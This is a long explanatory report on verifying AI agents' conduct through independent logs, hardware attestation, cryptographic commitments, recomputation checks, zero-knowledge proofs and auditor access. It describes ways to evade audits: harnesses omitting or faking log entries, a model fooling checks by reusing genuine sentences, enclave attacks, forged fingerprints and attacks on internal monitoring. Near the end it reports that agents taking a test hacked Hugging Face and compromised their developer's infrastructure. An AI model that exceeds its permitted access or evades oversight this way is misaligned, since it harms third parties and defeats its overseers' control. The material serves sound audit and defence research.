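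The third condition is completeness, which the auditor has to establish separately from integrity. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries don't prove that no entries are missing. They all remain valid if the harness omits a refund, because they protect only the entries that were recorded.

These conditions explain why one proven violation can refute a claim that is much harder to support. Let A be all the refunds above €500 that the agent made in March, and let L be the refunds the auditor can examine. Even if every refund in L had an approval, the claim follows only if

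A ⊆ L

which means that L contains every refund in A. The agent's log can't establish this about itself. A refutation also has one completeness requirement of its own. To prove that a refund had no approval, the auditor needs a complete approval history for the period in which someone could have approved it.

Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an action is too generous, as the modified version of Aider shows. The three conditions are still necessary without this assumption, because dropping it only increases the number of histories that could have produced a log. Dropping it does affect refutation, because the auditor could no longer treat an entry in the agent's log as proof that the action happened. The conditions are also not sufficient. For example, an independent record of refunds is not enough if the agent can pay customers in a way that bypasses it.

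### One claim and five states of evidence

The teaching case about the firm's emails shows how the verdict changes with the evidence. Two of those emails appeared earlier. The claim is still that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with policy P-7. The approval that P-7 requires must be for a grant. The firm's authorization server issues each grant as a permission that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. The auditor can use the agent's log, the authorization server's log and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

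| Evidence | Verdict on the email | What it means for the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | No email to judge | Undecidable |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree, and the server holds an approved grant | Complies | Undecidable until the auditor has checked every other email |
| Email tx-23: the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the complete server log contains no grant | Violates | Contradicted |
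| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable | Undecidable without tx-23 |
| The agent's signed log is valid and contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email | Undecidable without tx-23 |

For tx-19, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching recipient and attachment hash. These records are strong evidence because three separate writers produced them, but they cover only one email.

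The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the email is still unresolved. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the agent's account, in which case it falls outside the claim. Without the gateway's list, the auditor would have had three emails and a valid signature, and no reason to look for a fourth email.

To check the refund claim, the auditor can search the agent's log for each payment on the payment provider's list to find missing entries, then search the list for each logged refund to find invented ones. Comparing totals is not enough, because a missing refund and an invented one can cancel out. The auditor should match individual payment references, such as P-882, then check each refund against the approval history.

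### Are signed logs enough?

A signed log can be missing events, though an operator might argue that it should be enough here because other fields accept signed logs as evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder*, the recording tool mentioned earlier, provides about as much protection as a log can have. It links entries in a hash chain and publishes checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. But it explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does.

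The objection is reasonable when the auditor has other grounds to trust the harness. If engineers have compared a harness with an outside record over many runs and found no gaps, a signed log from the same version is good evidence, because the signature rules out later changes. Most unaltered logs in *Hearsay* were also sound. Dai and colleagues found misleading entries or gaps in 33 of 365, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

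A signed log can also be enough to refute a claim. If the retailer's own signed entry records that the approval system returned "withdrawn" two seconds before the agent paid €620, the retailer will struggle to dispute the violation. Proving that every refund complied, or that the agent never did something, requires evidence from outside the log.

### Testing a second writer

Dai and colleagues built such a record for coding agents. A harness has to communicate with its model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded both. A logging proxy, a program between the harness and the model, stored every request and reply. Other software recorded each process the agent started and each file it changed. The resulting ledger was outside the harness's control and had its own hash chain and timestamps from a public service.

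Ordinary code then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Text found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and text found only in the record had been invented or changed. The comparison needed a short rule for dividing each log format into messages and tool calls, and exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

In the 28 runs with the modified Aider, these checks found every missing reply and every invented paragraph. The researchers then used the checks as an auditor would, on one unfamiliar record at a time:

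| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses running DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses running GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses running GPT-5.5, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the researchers had read those records before writing some of the exemptions. For the other two rows, they fixed the rules before any of the records existed. In the 84-record test, the checks also correctly flagged 15 of SWE-agent's unaltered records, which were missing tool calls. To test whether the rules were too lenient, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks, and the checks flagged all of them.

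They also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false text that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all succeeded, because the check looked only for a matching sentence in the ledger. A one-line correction let each ledger sentence match only one sentence in the record. The corrected check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, though it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

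The mechanical comparison was essential because giving the AI readers the ledger along with the record changed the share of runs in which they identified the fault by only about two percentage points in the main test. The ledger's overhead was modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, although the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it kept repeated copies of some files.

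The study used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it doesn't show how well the checks would work on an agent that runs for weeks. The retailer could still use the same arrangement. A proxy would record what the retailer's model received and produced, while the payment provider and the approval system would record what happened outside the model.

### Actions that bypass the second writer

A second writer records only what passes through it. If the retailer's agent can also compensate customers with store credit, the payment provider's list won't include that credit. The auditor therefore needs a list of every tool and credential the agent could use to pay someone. Each one should either go through an independent writer or be unavailable to the agent.

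Dai and colleagues enforced this in the GPT-5.5 runs by blocking all network access from each harness except through the proxy. No harness made an outside connection in any of the 84 runs in the main test. The researchers also gave the harness and the ledger software separate database permissions, so the harness could not write entries in the ledger software's name.

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a more general design, which they have not yet tested. Independent recorders would observe every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and task handover. Each recorder would number the events it observes, so deleting event 52 would leave a visible gap between 51 and 53. The numbering has to happen outside the harness, because a harness that left out a refund could give the refund's number to the next event.

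Numbering can't reveal an event that no recorder observed. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish, before the system starts, a signed list of which channels the recorders cover and which known channels they don't. After an incident, an investigator could use the list to distinguish evidence the operator never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared. The list would still omit any channel that nobody knew about.

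### Collusion between writers

Two logs offer little protection if the same person can edit both. One administrator may control the databases for both the retailer's agent and its approval system, even if the two systems belong to different departments. The approval system could also copy its entries from the agent's messages, and then both records would come from the agent.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a way to grade the independence of an audit that also helps with choosing a second writer. It considers who controls the auditor (P), whether the auditor shares underlying technology with the system under audit (S), and who produced the evidence (E). The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

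grade = min(P, S, E)

A regulator who read only the agent's account of its own conduct would therefore get the bottom grade, even with no connection to the operator. A model checking invoices written by a model from the same family would too, because the two may make the same mistakes.

The operator who runs the ledger in *Hearsay* could rewrite it, so Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of the calls. All 708 copies from the 84-run test matched the ledger exactly. Two harnesses tested later received the provider's replies in a continuous stream. For these, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls, though all of those matched too. The researchers collected the copies from the 84-run test within 24 hours, but an auditor who arrives months later could get copies only if the provider still had them.

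Even a provider's copy doesn't help if the provider colludes with the operator. According to Sardianos and colleagues, an investigator can't defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation. A design can at most make the recorder's account conflict with records held by others. For a refund, the retailer's bank and the customer's bank hold such records, and neither has an obvious reason to help the retailer hide a payment.

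Frequent audits cannot replace evidence of this kind. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model agents that can hide misconduct. They find that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads agents to hide the rest better. They also find that if evidence is easy enough to erase, no penalty or audit frequency deters every type of agent.

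### Shared accounts

An auditor can't determine who sent the fourth email in Zhao's case because the gateway recorded the account but not who was using it. The same problem would arise if Ben and the retailer's agent both issued refunds through one login. The payment provider's list of refunds would be complete and accurate, but an auditor couldn't tell from it which ones the agent had made.

Zhao suggests having the gateway record an identifier for the program that sent each email. The retailer could also give the agent its own login, which no employee can use. An article in Fortune (2026) describes a more detailed approach for shopping agents, in which the agent's provider signs an authorisation record that identifies the account, the agent and the task. The retailer and the payment service can both check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. The user approves the limits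 of the task before the agent starts, and the provider keeps the user's original request so that investigators can compare it with those limits.

This settles the question only if the agent alone has its credential. If an employee copies it, the employee's refunds will again look like the agent's. Similarly, someone who steals a manager's password can enter approvals under that manager's name, so Zhao has to assume that an approval came from the account's holder.

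### State that no outside party sees

A logging proxy would have captured the agent's saved note about order 4471, because the harness had to send the note to the model as part of Wednesday's working context. The auditor could read what the model received even if the harness had not logged it. But the proxy can't show whether the note was true or where it came from. The checks in *Hearsay* compare the model's replies, its tool calls and the results it receives, but don't examine the instructions the harness writes, because no independent party observed their origin. The recorder for memory writes that Sardianos and colleagues propose would help by capturing the note when the agent saved it.

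A harness can also give the model false information and write the same falsehood in its log. Dai and colleagues did this by changing failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them, so the proxy's record was false too. The software watching the agent's surroundings had recorded each test's exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The codes revealed all 11 false results, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The retailer therefore needs more than a proxy. If the harness changed "withdrawn" to "approved" before passing the answer to the model, only the approval system's own history would reveal the change.

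The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy doesn't record it. The ledger in *Hearsay* had only the exit code for that step. A log could therefore contain false details about a final refund confirmation without conflicting with the proxy's record, and the auditor would need the payment provider's copy to check them.

Some state stays on the model provider's servers. When OpenAI's server compacts a Codex conversation into an encrypted item, a proxy can store the item but can't read it. After a faulty rollback, a server's cache can still reflect text that no longer appears in any request, so the proxy would record an action that the request doesn't explain. A proxy also records the model's name as the provider reports it, and can't check which weights produced the reply. Evidence about the item's contents, the cache or the weights has to come from the machines that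 run the model.

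## Attestation and cryptographic proof of what ran

The model name that the retailer's proxy gets from the provider can be wrong or incomplete without any fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some scored only 61–72% for similarity to a reference version on rough measures of tool calling. It also mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that degraded outputs for weeks before anyone found it.

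An auditor can get better evidence from secure hardware, commitments to the data a system used, rerunning the model, or a mathematical proof of the computation. These methods establish which software ran and on what input, but not whether the input was true. The verdict on order 4471 depends on whether the input was true.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware also encrypts the enclave's memory. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software an enclave is running. If the retailer moved its harness into one, the process would go like this:

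1. The retailer publishes the harness's code and build instructions, so that anyone can build it and calculate the hash it should have.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and the software it loads. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The software inside can add data of its own, such as a new public key or a random number from the auditor, which shows that the answer is recent.
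4. The hardware signs the measurements and the added data with a private key that should never leave it.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurements with the expected hash.

An auditor can leave checking the attestation evidence to a specialist. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture separates the attester, which produces the evidence, from the verifier, which checks it, and the relying party, which acts on the result.

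Attestation partly solves the problem of a harness that writes false records. The modified version of Aider described earlier would have had a different measurement from the published one, so an auditor would have rejected it before reading its log. If the published harness logs every refund, and the payment credential exists only inside the enclave, the auditor can inspect the code once instead of trusting the retailer about each run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies remote attestation to agents and presents enclaves as an alternative with less overhead than the zero-knowledge proofs discussed below.

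### An audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Both sides check the enclave's attestation before sending encrypted files to the enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. That enclave returns the response with a signed statement linking the response to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

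The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave could not use a GPU and had limited memory, so the prototype used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four ordinary cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
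| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 10% slower than four ordinary cores but cost 2.2 times as much because it required a larger machine. Most of the 48-fold price difference between the enclave and the GPU comes from running on CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in enclave support to have an overhead as low as fivefold, but they did not measure one. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

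### Weaknesses of secure hardware

Everyone who relies on an attestation must trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in this prototype was also the cloud company running the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This protects the result but increases the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model or the questions.

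Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. Side-channel attacks reveal secrets through traces such as timing or patterns of memory use. In other attacks, the host machine interferes with the enclave, or makes two memory addresses refer to the same physical location so that it can tamper with protected data. Manufacturers have fixed some of these problems; AMD, for instance, released firmware updates against the memory-address attack. Because the measurements cover firmware, an auditor can refuse attestations from machines that lack a fix, but only with an up-to-date list of acceptable versions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the freshness of this reference data among the factors that determine an attestation's strength.

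Intel and AMD consider attacks that require attaching equipment to a server's memory to be outside the protection their products promise. That may be reasonable for a customer who rents a server and mainly fears remote attackers. In an audit, however, the suspected party may own the server and have unlimited time alone with it. If that party extracted the key that signs attestations, it could produce valid attestations for software that never ran in an enclave. Renting the server from an independent cloud company makes this harder, because the suspected party would then need help from that company's staff.

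### Approved software and false memories

Attestation measures the software loaded at the start, but the agent's notes arrive later as data, so even a perfect enclave will run the approved harness on a false memory. The measurements are the same whether the agent saved a note because of a real approval or because of a customer's message. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make the broader point in *AI Identity* that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

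*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has a similar limitation. Before each run, its monitor compares the agent's model, approved tools and a hash of its system prompt with stored values, and blocks the run if any differ. A false note changes none of these, so these checks wouldn't detect it. The checks are also unsigned and take place within a simulation, and the system doesn't repeat them for agents that the request reaches later.

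Schnabl and colleagues avoid leftover state by giving every session a new enclave with cleared memory and no permanent storage. This would prevent a server's cache from carrying text into another session, but a faulty rollback could still leave old entries in the cache during a session. The design also doesn't suit an agent that has to remember things, because the agent must load its memory from outside the enclave. On Wednesday, the retailer could supply Monday's copy, made before the agent had saved anything about the withdrawal. That copy would still decrypt and carry a valid signature. To prevent this, the enclave needs a reliable way to identify the latest copy, such as a version number kept by an independent party.

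Attestation can also cover the agent's conduct as well as its software. AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it is authorised to do. Checking the refund this way would still require the approval's current status from the approval system, because the agent's note can't supply it.

### Committing to a memory store

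The harness can at least commit to the memories it loaded, so that nobody can change them afterwards. A commitment is a short value that binds its author to some data without revealing it. A company can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, and to a prompt by publishing a hash of the prompt combined with a random number, called a salt. The salt prevents others from discovering the prompt by hashing guesses.

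One hash of the whole memory store would also work, but checking it would require the whole store, including notes about unrelated people. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. Suppose the retailer's agent has four saved memories, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Hash of salt and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna wants to confirm every payment | 3fa0 |
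| 2 | Manager approved €620 refund on order 4471 | 91c7 |
| 3 | Ben needn't confirm refunds under €100 | e25b |
| 4 | Customer on order 5120 prefers email | 08d4 |

The harness joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the two results:

H(3fa0 ‖ 91c7) = 6b12

H(e25b ‖ 08d4) = c9e6

H(6b12 ‖ c9e6) = 47af

The last value, 47af, is the root, and it depends on every entry. The harness sends it to an outside timestamping service on Wednesday, before the agent pays. In June, the auditor asks for the note about order 4471. The retailer supplies entry 2 with its salt, plus the hashes 3fa0 and c9e6. The auditor hashes the entry to get 91c7, combines it with 3fa0 to get 6b12, and combines that with c9e6 to get 47af. The result matches Wednesday's root, so the note was in the store in exactly this form. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other three entries.

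The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the size of the store. A store with a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and with SHA-256 they take up 640 bytes. Computing the tree is fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same structure to the intermediate values of a model's calculation, and reports that committing to the entire record of a Llama-2-7B run took 5.8 milliseconds.

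This check proves that an entry was present, but not that one was absent. Revealing entry 2, for example, doesn't show whether the store also contained a note about the withdrawal. To show that it didn't, the retailer could sort the entries by order number and reveal the two on either side of where the note would be. The auditor would also need assurance that the whole tree was sorted, which an attested harness could provide.

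The auditor doesn't have to trust the retailer to preserve the old entries, but does have to trust that the agent used this store and not another. The root also can't show whether the manager approved the refund, or whether the harness retrieved the note from the store. To show the retrieval, the harness has to commit separately to the exact working context for each step. Even then, a note in the context may not have influenced the payment.

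### Rerunning the model despite rounding

If an auditor has the model's weights and the full context, the most direct check is to run the model again, but rounding often makes the results differ slightly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most probable token. The auditor therefore needs a way to tell whether a difference comes from rounding or from a different model or prompt.

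*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's largest activations, which change little with rounding. During text generation, the server saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor later feeds the prompt and response through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the response, and compares the new activations with the saved ones.

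Computers store such numbers in two parts, an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the digits. A run fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much. The method made no errors in tests with several kinds of GPU and software. Honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. Using another model changed at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the subject of poverty, or praise tacos changed at least 67.

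This makes recomputation unusually useful for detecting hidden state. If the retailer gives the auditor Wednesday's context without the note about order 4471, the activations recomputed from that text should differ from the fingerprint saved when the agent paid. The auditor would then know that something was missing, but not what. The same comparison could expose a server that continued from an old cache. In the study of faulty rollbacks, rerunning the remaining transcript would have given a different result for every wrong delivery.

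However, Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt are harder to detect than the ones they tested. The auditor also needs to know that the fingerprint dates from Wednesday. Otherwise, the retailer could delete the note, run the model on the edited text and save a new fingerprint that matches it.

Karvonen and colleagues identify a related problem. A provider could write any response it liked, feed it through the correct model and produce valid fingerprints, although the model would never have chosen those words. Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words instead. Many servers select each token by adding random noise to the model's score for every candidate and taking the highest total:

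zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is the noise. The noise comes from a seed, so an auditor who has the same seed can reproduce it. The auditor then calculates how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. If the highest total is 14.20 and the provider's token has 14.19, rounding probably explains the difference, but it would be a very poor explanation if the provider's token had 9.20.

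Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Averaging the differences over 300 tokens almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the uncompressed one. Detecting compression of the KV cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the method often missed a small change in temperature when it had to allow for several kinds of GPU.

A refund call may contain only a few dozen tokens, and a slightly altered model will usually produce the same ones. Token-DiFR is therefore better suited to checking a provider's whole service than to settling a dispute over one payment. Karvonen and colleagues' version of activation fingerprints detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. Using both methods checks the model's computation and its choice of tokens.

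Recomputation is fast. Ong and colleagues report 0.26 milliseconds per token to create fingerprints for a 13-billion-parameter model and 81 milliseconds to check them. But the auditor must have the weights and read the full context, so outsiders can't check closed models this way. The provider of a closed model could instead rerun it themselves or admit an auditor to their premises.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

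A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check a model's calculation without the weights and without rerunning it. The provider first commits to the weights. It then runs the model and proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, r is the random seed, y is the output, and F is the exact procedure for calculating one from the others. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing beyond the truth of this statement, so the weights and any private part of the prompt stay secret.

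The provider turns the model into a very long list of equations, in which each intermediate value has to follow from earlier ones. It commits to all of these values, and the proof system combines the equations into polynomials. The auditor's software then checks the polynomials at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree on at most d inputs. If the point comes from a set of |𝔽| possible values, a false equation passes with probability at most

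d / |𝔽|

With a degree of 1,000 and about 2¹²⁴ possible points, that probability is negligible. The random points come from a hash of the commitments, so the provider can't know them before committing to its values.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. The 2024 system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a much faster system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic released at about the same time:

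| System | Model | Speed | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion active per token | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | About 18.8 MB | Yes |

The systems prove somewhat different things, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Sable checks every token of a response, along with the random sampling and the point where the response stops. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token after a 1,024-token passage.

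Proving a response with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is a lot for every customer message but very little for a €620 refund. The calculation is exactly repeatable, so the retailer could save commitments to its inputs and produce a proof only if an auditor asks. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core. Each proof reveals some intermediate values, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct secret weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for open-weight models.

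### The difference between the proved model and the real one

Exact proofs require whole numbers, but models normally calculate with rounded decimals, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with an integer version. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer models scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU than the originals. The provider has to serve the integer version to customers, because a proof about that version is weak evidence about a refund that the original model requested.

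Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by proving the calculation that the server actually performed, within a tolerance for rounding. To limit the cost, the proof covers only a random sample of the computation and the generated tokens. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

This is effective against a provider that runs a cheaper model, since most of the work is then wrong, but it is weak against small changes. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and stay within the permitted limit. If 105 samples were spread evenly over a response of 1,000 tokens, one altered token would escape detection about 90% of the time, and a single token can change a refund from €62 to €620. Song excludes such small tampering from the guarantee. In the largest complete test so far, proving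 a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds at a looser security setting, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version hides everything it should.

Other researchers reduce the resources that proofs require by working one layer at a time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks a random selection of layers and was tested on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the proof for each part of a layer below 4 kilobytes, but it was measured on layers much narrower than those in large models.

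### Proofs about sessions and audit results

A proof covers hidden state only if its statement includes that state. Song's design covers more than most. Its model commitment includes the provider's hidden instructions, and each proof refers to commitments to the session's state before and after the response. Without reading the session's contents, an auditor could therefore detect that it had resumed from the wrong state. The design doesn't cover text that a different model produced, such as a summary from compaction, unless the provider commits to that model as well. It also doesn't prove that tool results are true. If the harness changed "withdrawn" to "approved" before passing the approval system's answer to the model, the provider could still prove that the model had responded correctly to "approved".

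The same mathematics can prove the result of an audit. The retailer would commit cryptographically to its refund and approval records, and the auditor would specify a check, such as whether every refund above €500 had an approval, not withdrawn before payment, for the same order and amount. The retailer would run the check on the committed records and prove that they passed, without revealing any customer's details. Comparing amounts and dates takes far less computation than running a language model, so this proof should also take much less computation to produce than the ones above.

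The proof would still be valid if the retailer had left an unapproved refund out of its records before committing to them. Marino and Lane require compliance information to be complete and up to date as well as attestable, though they describe attestation without direct access as an open problem. The payment provider could commit to the list of payments, and an independently run approval system could commit to the history of approvals, so that the retailer would have to prove its answer from records it had not written.

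## How much access auditors need and what they get

A proof lets the retailer convince an auditor without showing its records, but it is simpler to let the auditor see them. Auditors' access ranges from typing questions into a public product to working in a developer's office with something close to a staff account. In voluntary audits, the developer decides how much access to grant.

### Levels of access

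*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see and do. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each token or a few of its activations. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets the auditor train it further (fine-tuning). "De facto white-box" access lets the auditor run the same analyses on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights.

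Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and runs it, such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues don't list logs, memory stores or approval histories by name, but these fit best under deployment details. An auditor can have all of the weights and none of this information, or the reverse. For order 4471, the different kinds of access would help as follows:

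| Access | What the auditor can do | What it adds on order 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | How often the agent pays similar refunds today |
| Grey-box | Also see, for example, token probabilities | How close the agent comes to asking for approval instead |
| White-box, or de facto white-box | Examine, rerun and retrain the model | Evidence of why the model paid, if the auditor also has Wednesday's context |
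| Outside-the-box | Read logs, settings, memory stores and other records | The approval's dated history, which decides the verdict |

The retailer's auditor can therefore reach a verdict without access to the model. An auditor checking a rule against deceiving customers might need both the model's internals and the records.

### The argument against queries alone

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading systems were voluntary. As far as the public knew, they relied on queries and limited documentation, such as model cards (developers' summaries of their models). One objection to relying on queries is that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

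Queries also test the whole system at once, so if a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. Similarly, the auditor can't tell whether an agent's behavior comes from its model, harness or memory. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault, and a system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

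White-box access helps with some of these problems. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the weights would affect the output, so an auditor who has them can search for harmful inputs automatically instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities the model doesn't normally display. Casper and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny requires more access, and that auditors should always state what access they had.

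*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and let auditors test situations that haven't occurred yet. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper accepts that some audits need more and examines which ones.

One of its arguments, that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, doesn't work well for agents. The argument is reasonable for a system that responds only to its input, but an agent also responds to its memory. Queries from a fresh account can therefore make an agent look much more reliable than it is for long-term users, as the experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed.

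### From finished models to internal systems

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or too narrow. A model may cause harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the monitors and procedures around the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to do this work itself, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute. For example, querying a finished model would not show whether the company's monitors cover all of its agents.

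The change is visible in the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Its list of publications includes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and two three-week attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring. A METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's system in early 2026, and in the autumn another METR employee did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

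For METR's broadest exercise so far, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

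The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. A company missing from such a report might have declined at the start or left after seeing unfavourable findings, so readers can't infer much from its absence.

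Companies could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it left out some interesting supporting details without comment. METR also admits that wanting to keep good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It sometimes withheld an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these choices makes the report easier to evaluate. Still, an auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for future access is less independent than one with a legal right to it.

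### 1,300 transcripts in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behavior. The opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR staff members and one person from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR took no payment.

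The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had written but could not test how it would act in a slightly different situation.

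According to Semafor, the evidence included roughly 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take one person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The three investigators had 18 working days between them.

The investigators used AI to read most of the material. They estimated that the tokens were worth about $400,000 at public prices, and OpenAI covered the expense. If all of that went to reading transcripts, each one cost roughly $300. The total is a lot of money for a nonprofit, and an auditor without free access to a large model might have had to examine only a small sample.

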